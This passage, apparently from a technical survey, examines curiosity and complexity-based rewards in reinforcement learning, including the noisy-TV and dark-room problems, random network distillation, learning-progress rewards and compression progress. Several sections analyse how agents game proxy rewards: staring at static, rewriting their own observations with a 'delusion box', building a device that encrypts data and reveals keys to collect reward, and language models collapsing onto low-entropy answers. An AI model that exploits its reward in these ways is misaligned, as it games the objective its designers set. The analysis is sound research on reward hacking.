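They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with model size and data. With unlimited computing time, the area estimate for a dataset of D symbols approaches

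β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

where D₀ and β are constants fitted to the loss curves. Putting in their constants for a trillion symbols gives about 90 billion bits for language and 5 billion for raw images of 32 by 32 pixels. Even for language, that is only about 3% of the total description length. These figures extrapolate fitted curves far beyond the image experiments, and they use the less rigorous estimate.

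### Is more structure more useful?

The reversed chess games, with the board first, had higher epiplexity as well as higher loss. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks first trained on the reversed games did about as well on chess puzzles as the other networks, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A method that chooses training text by how fast its loss is falling also produced higher estimated epiplexity and better results on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues present this as evidence that epiplexity correlates with performance on other tasks, but say it does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a given task.

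Two later papers criticise stronger claims. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) constructs a case in which ranking data by a measure of learned structure gives a different order from ranking it by performance on a different kind of data. The measure is closer to an ordinary description-length score than to formal epiplexity, and the result does not rule out a positive correlation in other cases.

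*Compositional Objectives* (2026) examines an approximation to epiplexity that a network can optimise directly. This score depends on how the variation in the network's internal features is spread across directions, and with total variation fixed, it favours an even spread. The paper gives an example of features that have the same spread but differ in how useful they are for a task, so an agent that maximised the score would have no reason to prefer the useful ones.

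## What does an agent do when it is rewarded for the proxy itself?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the data that an estimator scored, but an agent chooses its own data. If its reward is a code length, it gains by finding data on which the code length is wrong in its favour. A complete code length can only be wrong by being too high, so the harm depends on whether the agent is trying to raise or lower it.

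### Raising and lowering an upper bound

A complete code length L(x) is never less than K(x), so if L(x) is low, K(x) must be low too. When L(x) is high, K(x) may still be only a small fraction of it.

Suppose an agent can watch one of two streams, each a million bits long. The first is the cipher stream from earlier, whose key the agent doesn't have. The second is 500,000 coin flips followed by 500,000 zeros.

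| Stream | K | Code length | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher stream | at most 10,300 | about 1,000,000 | about 990,000 |
| Coin flips, then zeros | about 500,000 | about 500,000 | close to zero |

An agent that seeks complexity picks the cipher stream and gets at most 10,300 bits of complexity, when the other stream would have given it 500,000. An agent that seeks simplicity picks the other stream, which is also a mistake because the cipher stream is far simpler. This second agent is still right that about 500,000 bits are enough to describe the stream it chose, but that bound doesn't show how simple the rejected stream is.

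Searching harder makes the difference larger. Suppose 1,000 candidate strings all have a true complexity of 1,000 bits, and their slack roughly follows a bell curve with an average of 600 bits and a standard deviation of 100. (The fit can't be exact, since slack can't be negative.) The average code length is then 1,600 bits, the longest code is around 1,924 bits and the shortest is around 1,276. With a million candidates, the longest rises to about 2,086 bits and the shortest falls to about 1,114. All the candidates are equally complex, so both agents are choosing purely by slack. But as the agent that seeks simplicity searches more, it finds code lengths closer to the true complexity, while the other agent finds ones further from it.

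If the candidates also differ in true complexity, some of the winner's lead is real. When complexity and slack are independent and normally distributed, the real share is the variance of complexity divided by the sum of the two variances. That share is half when the two variances are equal and a tenth when slack has three times the standard deviation of complexity.

Practical predictors approximate K crudely and only from above. Schmidhuber (2010) doesn't see this as a problem in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*. He writes that some patterns will just be hard for the predictor to detect, and the agent will be discouraged from putting much effort into them. That is true of the agent he recommends, which earns reward only when its predictor improves. But an agent rewarded for the error itself keeps earning reward indefinitely from a pattern its predictor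 can't detect.

### How an agent that seeks simplicity loses its guarantee

The guarantee depends on L being a complete code length, and many practical scores are incomplete. A score that omits the predictor's description rewards memorisation, so an agent could record pure noise, train on it until the loss reached zero, and score as well as if it had found simple data. Schmidhuber warns of a predictor that "just stores the entire history". Counting the predictor's description or using a prequential code removes this reward for memorisation.

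Prediction errors measured in learned features don't bound the complexity of the observations either. Some agents use features designed to leave out anything the agent can't affect. A screen of static may then count as almost perfectly predictable, and an agent meant to look for simple data could stay in front of it.

### Curiosity as prediction error

Schmidhuber built the first of his curious agents in 1990. A recurrent neural network predicted the agent's inputs from its earlier actions and inputs. A second network chose the actions and received a reward proportional to the first network's errors. Schmidhuber expected errors to be large where the agent had little experience, so seeking them would take the agent to unfamiliar places, where its predictor would learn. In 2010, he wrote that this design "optimistically" assumed the predictor would improve where its error was high. If the errors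 come from noise, or from the predictor's own limits, the agent keeps returning to places where it can't learn anything.

This became known as the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, explain it with a standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

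total error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the randomness in the outcome itself. Bias is the error that would remain if the predictor's predictions were averaged over many different training samples of experience. Variance is how much its predictions would differ between those samples. A curious agent should look for high variance, since more experience reduces it, but the agent can observe only the total error. In terms of code lengths, noise roughly corresponds to complexity that no predictor can remove, while bias and variance correspond to slack.

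The decomposition also separates two failures that produce the same behaviour. If the static comes from a physical source of randomness, its exact K is high, and an agent that maximised K would be just as drawn to it. A better estimate of K wouldn't help, because the target is at fault. If a short program generates the static, its exact K is low and the agent is being rewarded for slack. Most experiments on the noisy-TV problem run in simulators, which normally generate their random numbers from a short program and a seed, so an agent that could compute K would recognise most of this static as simple.

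### Predicting only what the agent can affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) brought prediction-error curiosity back to prominence. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict the position of every leaf, and the leaves don't affect it. They therefore wanted features that represent only what the agent controls or what can affect it.

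To get these features, they trained a network on an inverse problem: predicting which action the agent had taken from the observations before and after it. This training does not push the network to represent the leaves, because their movement gives no information about the action. A second network predicted the next features from the current features and the action, and its squared error was the agent's reward.

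The main test was a nine-room maze in the video game Doom, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a vest and nothing otherwise. From a starting point 270 steps away, the curious agent learned to reach the vest in every run, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two thirds of its runs. An agent that was curious about raw pixels could reach the vest from the shorter distance but never did from the longer one.

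Pathak and colleagues then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. At the shorter distance, the agent with learned features still got a perfect score, and the pixel-based agent did much worse than before. This is good evidence that the features filter out irrelevant noise. It doesn't test the noisy-TV problem, however, because the noise filled the same part of the view wherever the agent went. The agent couldn't seek it out, and the noise added about the same amount to the pixel-based reward everywhere.

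### A television in the maze

A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never saw the score, and they weren't told when a game had ended, because that can reveal what the designers wanted. The reward was again the squared error in predicting features of the next observation. Besides the inverse-problem features, the researchers tried raw pixels, features from a network trained to compress images, and features from a network with fixed random weights.

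Agents with the inverse-problem features outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

Burda and colleagues suggest an explanation for why curious agents earned points without ever seeing the score. Game designers place new sights where they want players to go, and losing a life sends the agent back to an opening screen it can already predict, so prediction error follows progress through the game. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, every hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated. This link between prediction error and progress comes from how people design games, so it may not extend to other environments.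 Even in some Atari games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

The researchers hadn't seen the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they recreated it in a nine-room 3D maze with a reward only at the goal. An agent without curiosity never reached the goal, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both the random and the inverse-problem features, though some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

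The inverse-problem features did not filter out the noise because the agent now controlled it. Changing the channel changes the picture, so the picture helps predict the action and the features retain it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise present in the environment from noise that the agent triggers, and still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

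Burda and colleagues also explain why a better predictor wouldn't help. With a perfect model of a random environment, the expected log loss equals the entropy of the next observation, so the agent looks for the transitions with the highest entropy. With squared error, it looks for the highest variance. They add that a poor learning algorithm, too small a model or missing information can have the same effect in an environment with no randomness, in which case the agent is maximising slack.

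Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested one remedy in small grid worlds of four and six rooms, with a television that the agent could trigger. Their network predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error, and the reward is the squared error minus a multiple of that variance. This agent explored about as well as an ordinary curious agent when there was no television, and was the only one to explore much of the world when there was one. The subtraction would probably treat a cipher stream as noise too, since a network that can't predict the stream will learn to predict large errors on it. The agent would then avoid getting stuck on the stream but would have no incentive to look for the rule behind it.

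### Random network distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (RND), Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained the predictor to match the output of a second neural network instead of predicting the environment's future. This second network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network receives the same observation and learns to reproduce those numbers. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs.

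If the agent has seen many similar observations, the predictor has trained on them and its error is small. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of the digit.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

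- too little training on similar data
- randomness in the answer
- a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information
- a learning algorithm that fails to find the best predictor

Only prediction error caused by too little training on similar observations is useful for exploration. Random network distillation (RND) removes error caused by randomness because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. It also removes error caused by limited model capacity if the predictor is large enough to imitate the target network, as it is when both have the same architecture.

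RND also abandons the connection with complexity. A program can compute the target network's output for any observation from the network's design and the seed for its weights. The program's length is the same for every observation, so the exact complexity of the output, given the observation, never exceeds a constant. Nearly all of the RND error is therefore slack. The method works because this slack shrinks as the agent gains experience, which makes it a measure of unfamiliarity. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful learning algorithm could reproduce the target network everywhere and leave no reward, but argues that ordinary training doesn't generalise that well.

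They tested RND on six Atari games in which points are hard to find. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical agent whose predictor predicted the random features of the next observation instead of the current one. The table gives average final scores for three of the games.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Error in predicting the next observation | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
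| No curiosity reward | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for its error in predicting the next observation did worse than an agent with no curiosity reward. After training, it kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the emulator to repeat the previous action at random times, so when the agent stood near a doorway, it could not predict whether one more step would take it through. The two rooms look very different, which made the error large. The agent had built its behaviour around randomness that was part of the test's ordinary rules and had not been added to distract it.

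Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept approaching hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay unfamiliar because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

### Where RND fails

A random target network always gives the same output for the same observation, but television static never shows the same picture twice. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this in a 30-by-30 grid where each cell shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern, while in the right half, where the agent starts, the pixels are random on every visit. The agent's model has to learn which pattern belongs to which cell, and the researchers measured its error on the left half after 35,000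 steps.

| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.22 |
| RND, given the pixels | 6.84 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the world, which it had stopped visiting within a few thousand steps.

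RND did almost as badly when it received the pixels. There are 2^200 possible patterns, so the agent always sees one that its predictor has never trained on. The randomness is now in the predictor's input instead of its target, so the error from too little training on similar data, the one kind RND was meant to keep, never goes away. RND avoided the trap when it received the cell's position instead, but someone had to know in advance which part of the input was noise. Even then, it did only slightly better than moving at random. The experiment was small, and random movement works well in this world because no walls separate the agent from the learnable half.

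A second weakness comes from relying on a single random target. Before any training, all observations are equally unfamiliar and should earn the same reward. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) calculates what happens if the networks are linear. When the method uses N target networks, the expected difference between the rewards for two observations x₁ and x₂ is

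((1 + N)σ²/N) × (‖x₂‖² − ‖x₁‖²),

where σ² is the variance of the random weights and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. A bright image therefore earns more than a dark one, although the agent has seen neither. Going from one target network to many reduces the factor in front from 2σ² to nearly σ², so this difference is roughly halved. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also tries to make the rewards more consistent, by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution.

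RND is still used, and *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes it as a strong exploration method, but finds that seemingly small choices about the random target and the training can substantially affect its results. RND also has trouble with the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works once and the final room is behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed to save keys for the end. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward was too small to make this worthwhile, and the agent saved the keys only rarely and by accident.

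### Seeking predictability

An agent rewarded for low prediction error has the opposite problem, called the dark-room problem, because it can earn reward by turning off the lights. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that always stays in the dark, whose visual history is extremely compressible and soon completely predictable. The proxy is accurate here, since an unchanging black image has a low K as well as a low prediction error, so an agent that minimised exact K would also stay in the dark.

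The problem is best known as an objection to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Critics argued that people and animals can't be minimising surprise, since they don't retreat to dark rooms. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on the animal's own model. An animal whose model includes being fed, warm and active will find starving in the dark very surprising.

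The reply works for surprise but not for complexity, because the bound on K also includes the length of the model, and a model that specifies how an animal lives may be very long. An agent that minimises surprise under such a model seeks data that fit the model, whether or not those data have a short description. Its goal comes from the expectations that the designer, or evolution, built into the model.

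*SMiRL* (Berseth et al., 2019) relied on an unstable environment instead of giving the agent such expectations. Its agent fits a simple probability model to the states it has visited and receives a higher reward for states to which the model assigns a higher probability. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling whatever the agent does, it learned to clear rows because that keeps the board similar to those it has already seen. Keeping an environment predictable takes skill when it would otherwise become more and more disordered, but in a quiet environment the same reward would give the agent little reason to do anything.

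An agent that can alter its own inputs can make them predictable without seeking out a dark room. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it sees them. They considered four idealised agents, which seek reward, a goal defined by observations, correct predictions, and knowledge, and argued that the first three would use the box. The prediction-seeking agent can feed itself a sequence it already knows. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

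That last conclusion depends on the agent being ideal. Suppose instead that an agent is rewarded for the error of its predictor, which has limited computing time. If the agent could load the box with a cipher and a key that the predictor never sees, the predictor's error would stay high for as long as the box ran. The agent would then earn the reward meant for discovery from a short program it had written itself.

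Language models have recently been trained with rewards for predictability. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the entropy of these probabilities is low when the model is confident. Rewarding low entropy doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it can improve performance at first if the model is right more often when it is confident. But the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so a model that always gave the same answer would have zero entropy and get the highest reward. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested rewards of this kind on mathematical problems. Early in training, models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions improved about as much as with rewards for correct answers. With further training, they performed worse than before training began.

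## Does rewarding improvement in prediction repair the problem?

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get reward from static forever, because its predictor never gets better at predicting static. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the predictor's improvement instead. Static and dark rooms then stop producing reward, because neither leaves anything to learn. But the agent can now get reward by making data look complicated at first and simple later.

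### Paying for saved bits

Let h be the agent's whole history so far, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs to describe it. When training turns the compressor p_old into p_new, the agent receives

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Schmidhuber stresses that the old and new compressors must be compared on the same history. If the agent instead compared its error a minute ago with its error now, it could earn a reward by walking from a room full of static into a dark one, without learning anything.

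In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor trains in the background while the agent keeps acting. The reward may therefore arrive long after the actions that led to it, so the agent has trouble working out which actions to repeat. It can still learn where progress is likely. In his example, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box, even though it has never seen inside it.

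The total reward from a fixed history has a simple limit. If training produces the compressors p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, the rewards add up to

[C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h)] + [C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)] + … = C(p₀, h) − C(pₙ, h),

because every code length in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last code length cannot be less than K(h), apart from a constant. So a fixed history never pays more than the slack in its first code length. An agent that maximises prediction error can live off slack indefinitely, whereas this agent is paid only for removing it.

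### Why noise stops paying

A million coin flips almost certainly have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, and a compressor that stores them unchanged needs about the same number. An agent that starts with this compressor can shorten the encoding by almost nothing, so it gets almost no reward for improvement.

A predictor that starts with the wrong probability for the coin can get some reward at first. If it gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the coin is fair, its loss is 1.74 bits per flip on average. Learning that the coin is fair reduces the loss by 0.74 bits per flip, or about 737 bits on a history of 1,000 flips. After that, it gets no more reward from watching the coin.

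The argument works only if C is a code length that includes the predictor's description. Otherwise, memorising the flips would earn the agent up to a million bits of reward. Schmidhuber avoids this in his formal version, where C is the length of the entire program that prints the history.

His 1991 system used an approximation in which a second network learned to predict how much the predictor would change, and the agent's reward was proportional to that forecast. Static gave the predictor wildly varying training signals, but these signals hardly changed its weights in the long run, so the second network could learn to predict little change.

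### Information gain and knowledge-seeking agents

In 1995, Schmidhuber and two colleagues measured progress by how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the world. The information gain from an observation is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones.

An agent might consider a coin equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time. If the first flip is heads, the probability that the coin is biased rises from 0.5 to 0.64, an information gain of 0.06 bits. If it is tails, that probability falls to 0.17, a gain of 0.35 bits. The expected gain from the first flip is 0.15 bits. Over any number of flips, the expected total gain is at most one bit, because identifying the coin takes only one bit of information. The agent's cumulative log loss keeps growing with every flip.

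Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents did not need to distinguish surprise from information gain, because the two differ only when the world contains chance and these agents were designed for deterministic worlds. In a deterministic world, each hypothesis either predicts an observation with certainty or rules it out. If the hypotheses that survive an observation had a combined probability of 1/8 beforehand, the observation has a log loss of 3 bits and provides exactly 3 bits of information.

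In 2013, Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a knowledge-seeking agent for such worlds, whose utility is information gain. The agent works with any list of hypotheses, even an infinite one, provided the true environment is on the list. They prove that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take. This is a stronger guarantee than AIXI has, since AIXI may never test an action it wrongly believes to be ruinous. But the agent is uncomputable if its list includes every computable environment.

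Information gain and compression progress can also disagree. Suppose an agent is reading a book of random digits that it knows never changes. It learns something new about the world from every digit, so its information gain is high, but the digits have no pattern it could use to compress its history. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that compression progress counts the length of the model's description, while information gain usually leaves it out.

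### Learning Progress Monitoring

Calculating information gain requires a probability distribution over possible models. Hou and colleagues note that the usual methods for maintaining one are expensive and hard to scale to images. Their alternative, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), needs only two neural networks:

- The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
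- The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update.

The reward is the error model's predicted error minus the dynamics model's actual error, both measured as the logarithm of the mean squared error. On static, updating the dynamics model doesn't change its error, so the average reward is about zero once the error model has learned what error to expect. The logarithm brings the reward closer to a count of bits, as in the earlier conversion of squared error into code length.

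It would be simpler to keep a copy of the old dynamics model and compare the two errors directly. Hou and colleagues prove that comparison with a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. If the reward uses an average over earlier models, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, they prove that

reward ≥ (2/n) × information gain,

where n is the number of observations. Under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality allows a large reward with little gain. The theorem also averages over all the models the agent considered possible beforehand, whereas the algorithm averages over recent errors of one model.

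The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a zero always led to the same image, while an image of a one led to a random digit from two to nine. LPM's reward fell to about zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which subtracts a predicted variance from the squared error, took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the random pairs more reward. EDT, which rewards observations far from earlier ones in the same episode, kept giving them more reward.

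Next, the researchers let agents explore a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no outside reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. EDT led in the maze without noise with 1,276, while LPM reached about 1,269, a figure inferred from its overall average. LPM therefore explored more with the noisy wall than without it. Noise alone should not cause this, so small differences in this test may not mean much.

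The third test was a version of MountainCar, in which an agent drives an underpowered car in a valley. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the share of 100 position-speed regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
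| Distance from earlier observations (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Scaled distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in inverse-problem features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM's score fell the least when the researchers added noise, but four other methods beat it without noise. Its six-point lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because LPM's scores had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points over only five runs.

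Hou and colleagues also tested the methods on Atari games. They added two idle actions to each game, and in the noisy version these actions showed the agent random photographs. LPM did best in four of six comparisons, counting the noisy and noise-free versions separately. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and left it almost unchanged in Ms. Pac-Man. EME did best in Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, LPM began scoring within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. In a small maze with deadly lava, LPM did about as well as prediction error in learned features, and both did better than the other methods.

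These results support the claim that rewarding improvement protects an agent from noise, including noise the agent can switch on. The added noise was always random pixels, numbers or photographs, so there was nothing in it to learn. The tests do not show how LPM would treat a pattern that its model learns very slowly. With such a pattern, the improvement from one update to the next could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the errors.

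### Forgetting and relearning

Testing both compressors on the whole history takes more computation as the history grows. Schmidhuber's list of open problems includes finding out when an agent can measure progress accurately without these full tests. Basing the reward only on recent data takes less computation, but then an agent can be rewarded repeatedly for learning the same thing.

An agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with its own pattern. Learning either pattern shortens the description of that room's data by 400 bits, but the predictor is so small that learning one pattern erases the other. If progress counts only on data from the room the agent is in, the agent receives a reward of 400 bits on every visit. Forgetting a pattern never reduces the reward, because it happens while the agent is in the other room.

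Testing on the whole history removes this gain. Once the agent has stored equal amounts of data from both rooms, learning the second pattern saves 400 bits on one half and adds 400 to the other, so the reward is zero. The rule also has to let rewards go negative. If a code length falls from 1,000 bits to 600, rises back to 1,000 and falls to 600 again, an agent with signed rewards earns 400 − 400 + 400 = 400 bits, the same as if it had never forgotten. If negative rewards are treated as zero, the agent earns 800 bits and can earn another 400 with each further cycle.

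LPM's error model trains on a queue of the 100 to 128 most recent errors, so LPM rewards improvement relative to recent errors. Its dynamics model trains on stored experience from a separate memory, which should make forgetting less likely. Hou and colleagues do not test whether an agent could learn to gain reward by forgetting.

### Encrypting data and revealing the key

Even a perfect memory leaves another way to earn. The limit on total reward changes when the history grows, because each new observation adds slack that the agent can later remove. Suppose the agent starts with an empty history and a compressor of negligible length. Adding up the rewards from the definition then gives

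total reward = bits needed for each observation when it arrived − final code length of the history.

The first term is a prequential code length, so the total reward is the regret discussed earlier, except in how it treats the predictor's description. The agent receives more reward if its compressor discovers a pattern late. Suppose a 500-bit program prints the binary digits of pi. If the compressor finds the program after 1,000 digits, the agent receives about 500 bits of reward, and the remaining digits add none. If the compressor finds it only after a million digits, the agent receives about 999,500 bits. Discounting later rewards limits how long the agent benefits from waiting, but doesn't remove the incentive to wait.

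Schmidhuber had suggested that a drive to compress would lead an agent to science and art. After a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to him that the agent would get more reward by building a device that encrypts simple data and later reveals the key. Yudkowsky recounted the objection in his 2016 MIRI talk, *AI Alignment*.

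Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a random 256-bit key and shows the agent the result. The agent's compressor can only store this stream in full, which takes about a million bits. The device then shows the key. If the cipher takes 10,000 bits to describe, the compressor can now replace the stored stream with a program of about 10,300 bits, and the agent receives a reward of about 990,000 bits. In the next round the compressor already has the cipher, so the agent receives almost a million bits when the device shows a new key. The device has to choose the key and hide it until the stream has been stored, because a key in the agent's history would let the compressor decode the stream at once.

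Exact complexity would give almost no reward for this. The program that contains the key exists before anyone reveals the key, so K of the stream is at most about 10,300 bits throughout. If we measure the key's value as K(stream) − K(stream | key), it is at most about 256 bits, since a program that isn't given the key can include it in its own code. The other 999,700 or so bits of reward in each later round come from the limits of the compressor.

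The trick requires a compressor that can use the key. A neural network trained in the ordinary way would probably not learn to run a modern cipher, so an agent with such a predictor would get no more reward from the device than from static. A more capable compressor that could write programs would be easier to exploit. The reward also repeats only if the compressor has to change for each key. A file compressor that already searched for keys later in the file would shorten the new history without improving, so it would produce no reward. In Schmidhuber's formal version, the compressor is a program that prints the history, so every new key requires a new program and brings a new reward.

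*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk, in which an agent stores the output of a pseudorandom generator and then looks up its seed. The objection fails if running time is ignored and the compressor can be almost any program. The compressor can store a short piece from the start of the stream, try every seed until one reproduces that piece, and print the rest. The description is then already short before the agent looks up the seed, so doing so doesn't compress the data further.

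No published reply by Schmidhuber appears in these accounts. The New Atlantis (2009) covered his talk as he gave it but recorded neither the question nor an answer, and Looks thanks him for a discussion without reporting his view. Schmidhuber's own paper does offer an alternative measure that would shrink the payment:

C = length of the program + log of its running time.

Under this measure, trying all 2^256 keys adds about 256 bits to the total for the program without the key. Revealing the key removes the search, so it lowers that total by a little less than 256 bits instead of nearly a million. Looks finds an even smaller reduction, about log n bits, for a seed of n bits and a stream of 2^n bits, because printing such a long stream already takes about as long as trying every seed.

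This repair works only for an agent that can recognise the search program as a valid description without running it. A real compressor could not finish the search, so it would keep storing the stream in full, and the agent would still receive a reward of almost a million bits for the key. Looks accepts that the objection holds for agents with limited computing power, the kind Schmidhuber intended the principle for. As a remedy, he suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, so that the agent is rewarded for shortening a description of books or faces but not of a pseudorandom stream. The designer then has to decide in advance what is worth understanding, which the original proposal left to the agent.

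### Does past progress predict future progress?

An agent can measure compression progress only after spending computing time on the data, so it needs a forecast to choose what to study next. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask how far past progress on an object can forecast future progress, and they define interestingness as the compression progress that an agent can expect from further effort. They treat the object and the agent's compressed history as a single string, so an object also counts as interesting if it helps the agent compress its history further.

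Their theorems use Kolmogorov's structure function, which is based on describing a string by first describing a set that contains it. As the limit on the length of the set's description rises, the total description length stays level until the limit allows a better pattern, and then drops. Suppose the agent has followed this curve up to a limit of t bits, the last drop came at m bits, and the total is now k bits. The stagnation length is t − m.

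The chance of another drop depends on which strings the agent is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider three probability distributions, or priors. The length prior makes a string less likely the longer it is. The algorithmic prior is the distribution of outputs from a universal machine that runs random bits as its program, so it favours strings with short programs. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

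| Prior | Chance of another drop | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 2^−(t−m) | about 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | about 2^−(t−m) | about (k − t)/2 bits |
| Speed | close to zero | about (k − t)/2 bits |

Under the first two priors, ten more bits of stagnation make another drop about 1,000 times less likely. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. Practical methods often do the opposite and choose tasks by the size of the latest improvement.

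The first two chances look alike because the table leaves out a correction factor, which may be as large as a power of the string's length. Part of this factor cancels when the two priors are compared. If the rest is the same under both, another drop is about k − t − 1 times more likely under the algorithmic prior. When k is 1,000 and t is 200, this ratio is about 800, and the drop would save about 400 bits instead of 2, so the expected progress is about 160,000 times greater. For a single prior, the formula gives little information about short periods of stagnation because nothing cancels the correction. With a string of a million bits, the factor could be a million or more, enough to offset 20 bits of stagnation.

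The limits t and m also correspond to impossible running times. A limit of t bits represents the longest running time of any halting t-bit program, which grows faster than any computable function of t. The speed prior therefore assigns almost no probability to further progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a milder decline at realistic running times.

They checked this by running every program up to a certain size on three simple universal systems, for at most 100,000 steps each:

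- 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete two symbols from the start of a string and add others at the end (about 120 million programs)
- Rule 110, a cellular automaton, on a ring of 512 cells (about 34 million)
- Brainfuck, a programming language with very few instructions (about 2.3 billion)

For each output that several programs produced, the experiments tracked how the length of the shortest known program changed as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the longer it had been since a shorter program was found, the less progress remained on average. Recent progress was the best sign of further progress under the algorithmic prior, and results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110. The programs were tiny, with at most 11 instructions in Brainfuck, and the experiments used no learning agent. They therefore support the trend for exhaustive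 searches, but not yet for neural network training.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that some natural data behave differently. Biology and weather seem to offer new regularities at every level of detail, and for such data a long record of discoveries may be a better guide than how recent the last one was. A rule based on recency would also make an agent return to Yudkowsky's encryption device, which produces a breakthrough every time it reveals a key.

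An agent could instead learn to forecast its progress from experience, as reinforcement learning does when progress is the reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber give several reasons why this is hard. The correct forecast keeps changing, because the agent may learn little today from an object it learned from yesterday. Getting a single training example can require a full round of training on an object to measure how much the agent learns from it. And when a predictor improves after training on many batches of data, it is very hard to tell which of them caused the improvement. Planning ahead with exact probabilities avoids learning the forecast, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Schmidhuber had already noted that traditional reinforcement learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best behaviour when the rewards shrink as the agent collects them.

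## Why does training on a learned complexity estimate become unstable?

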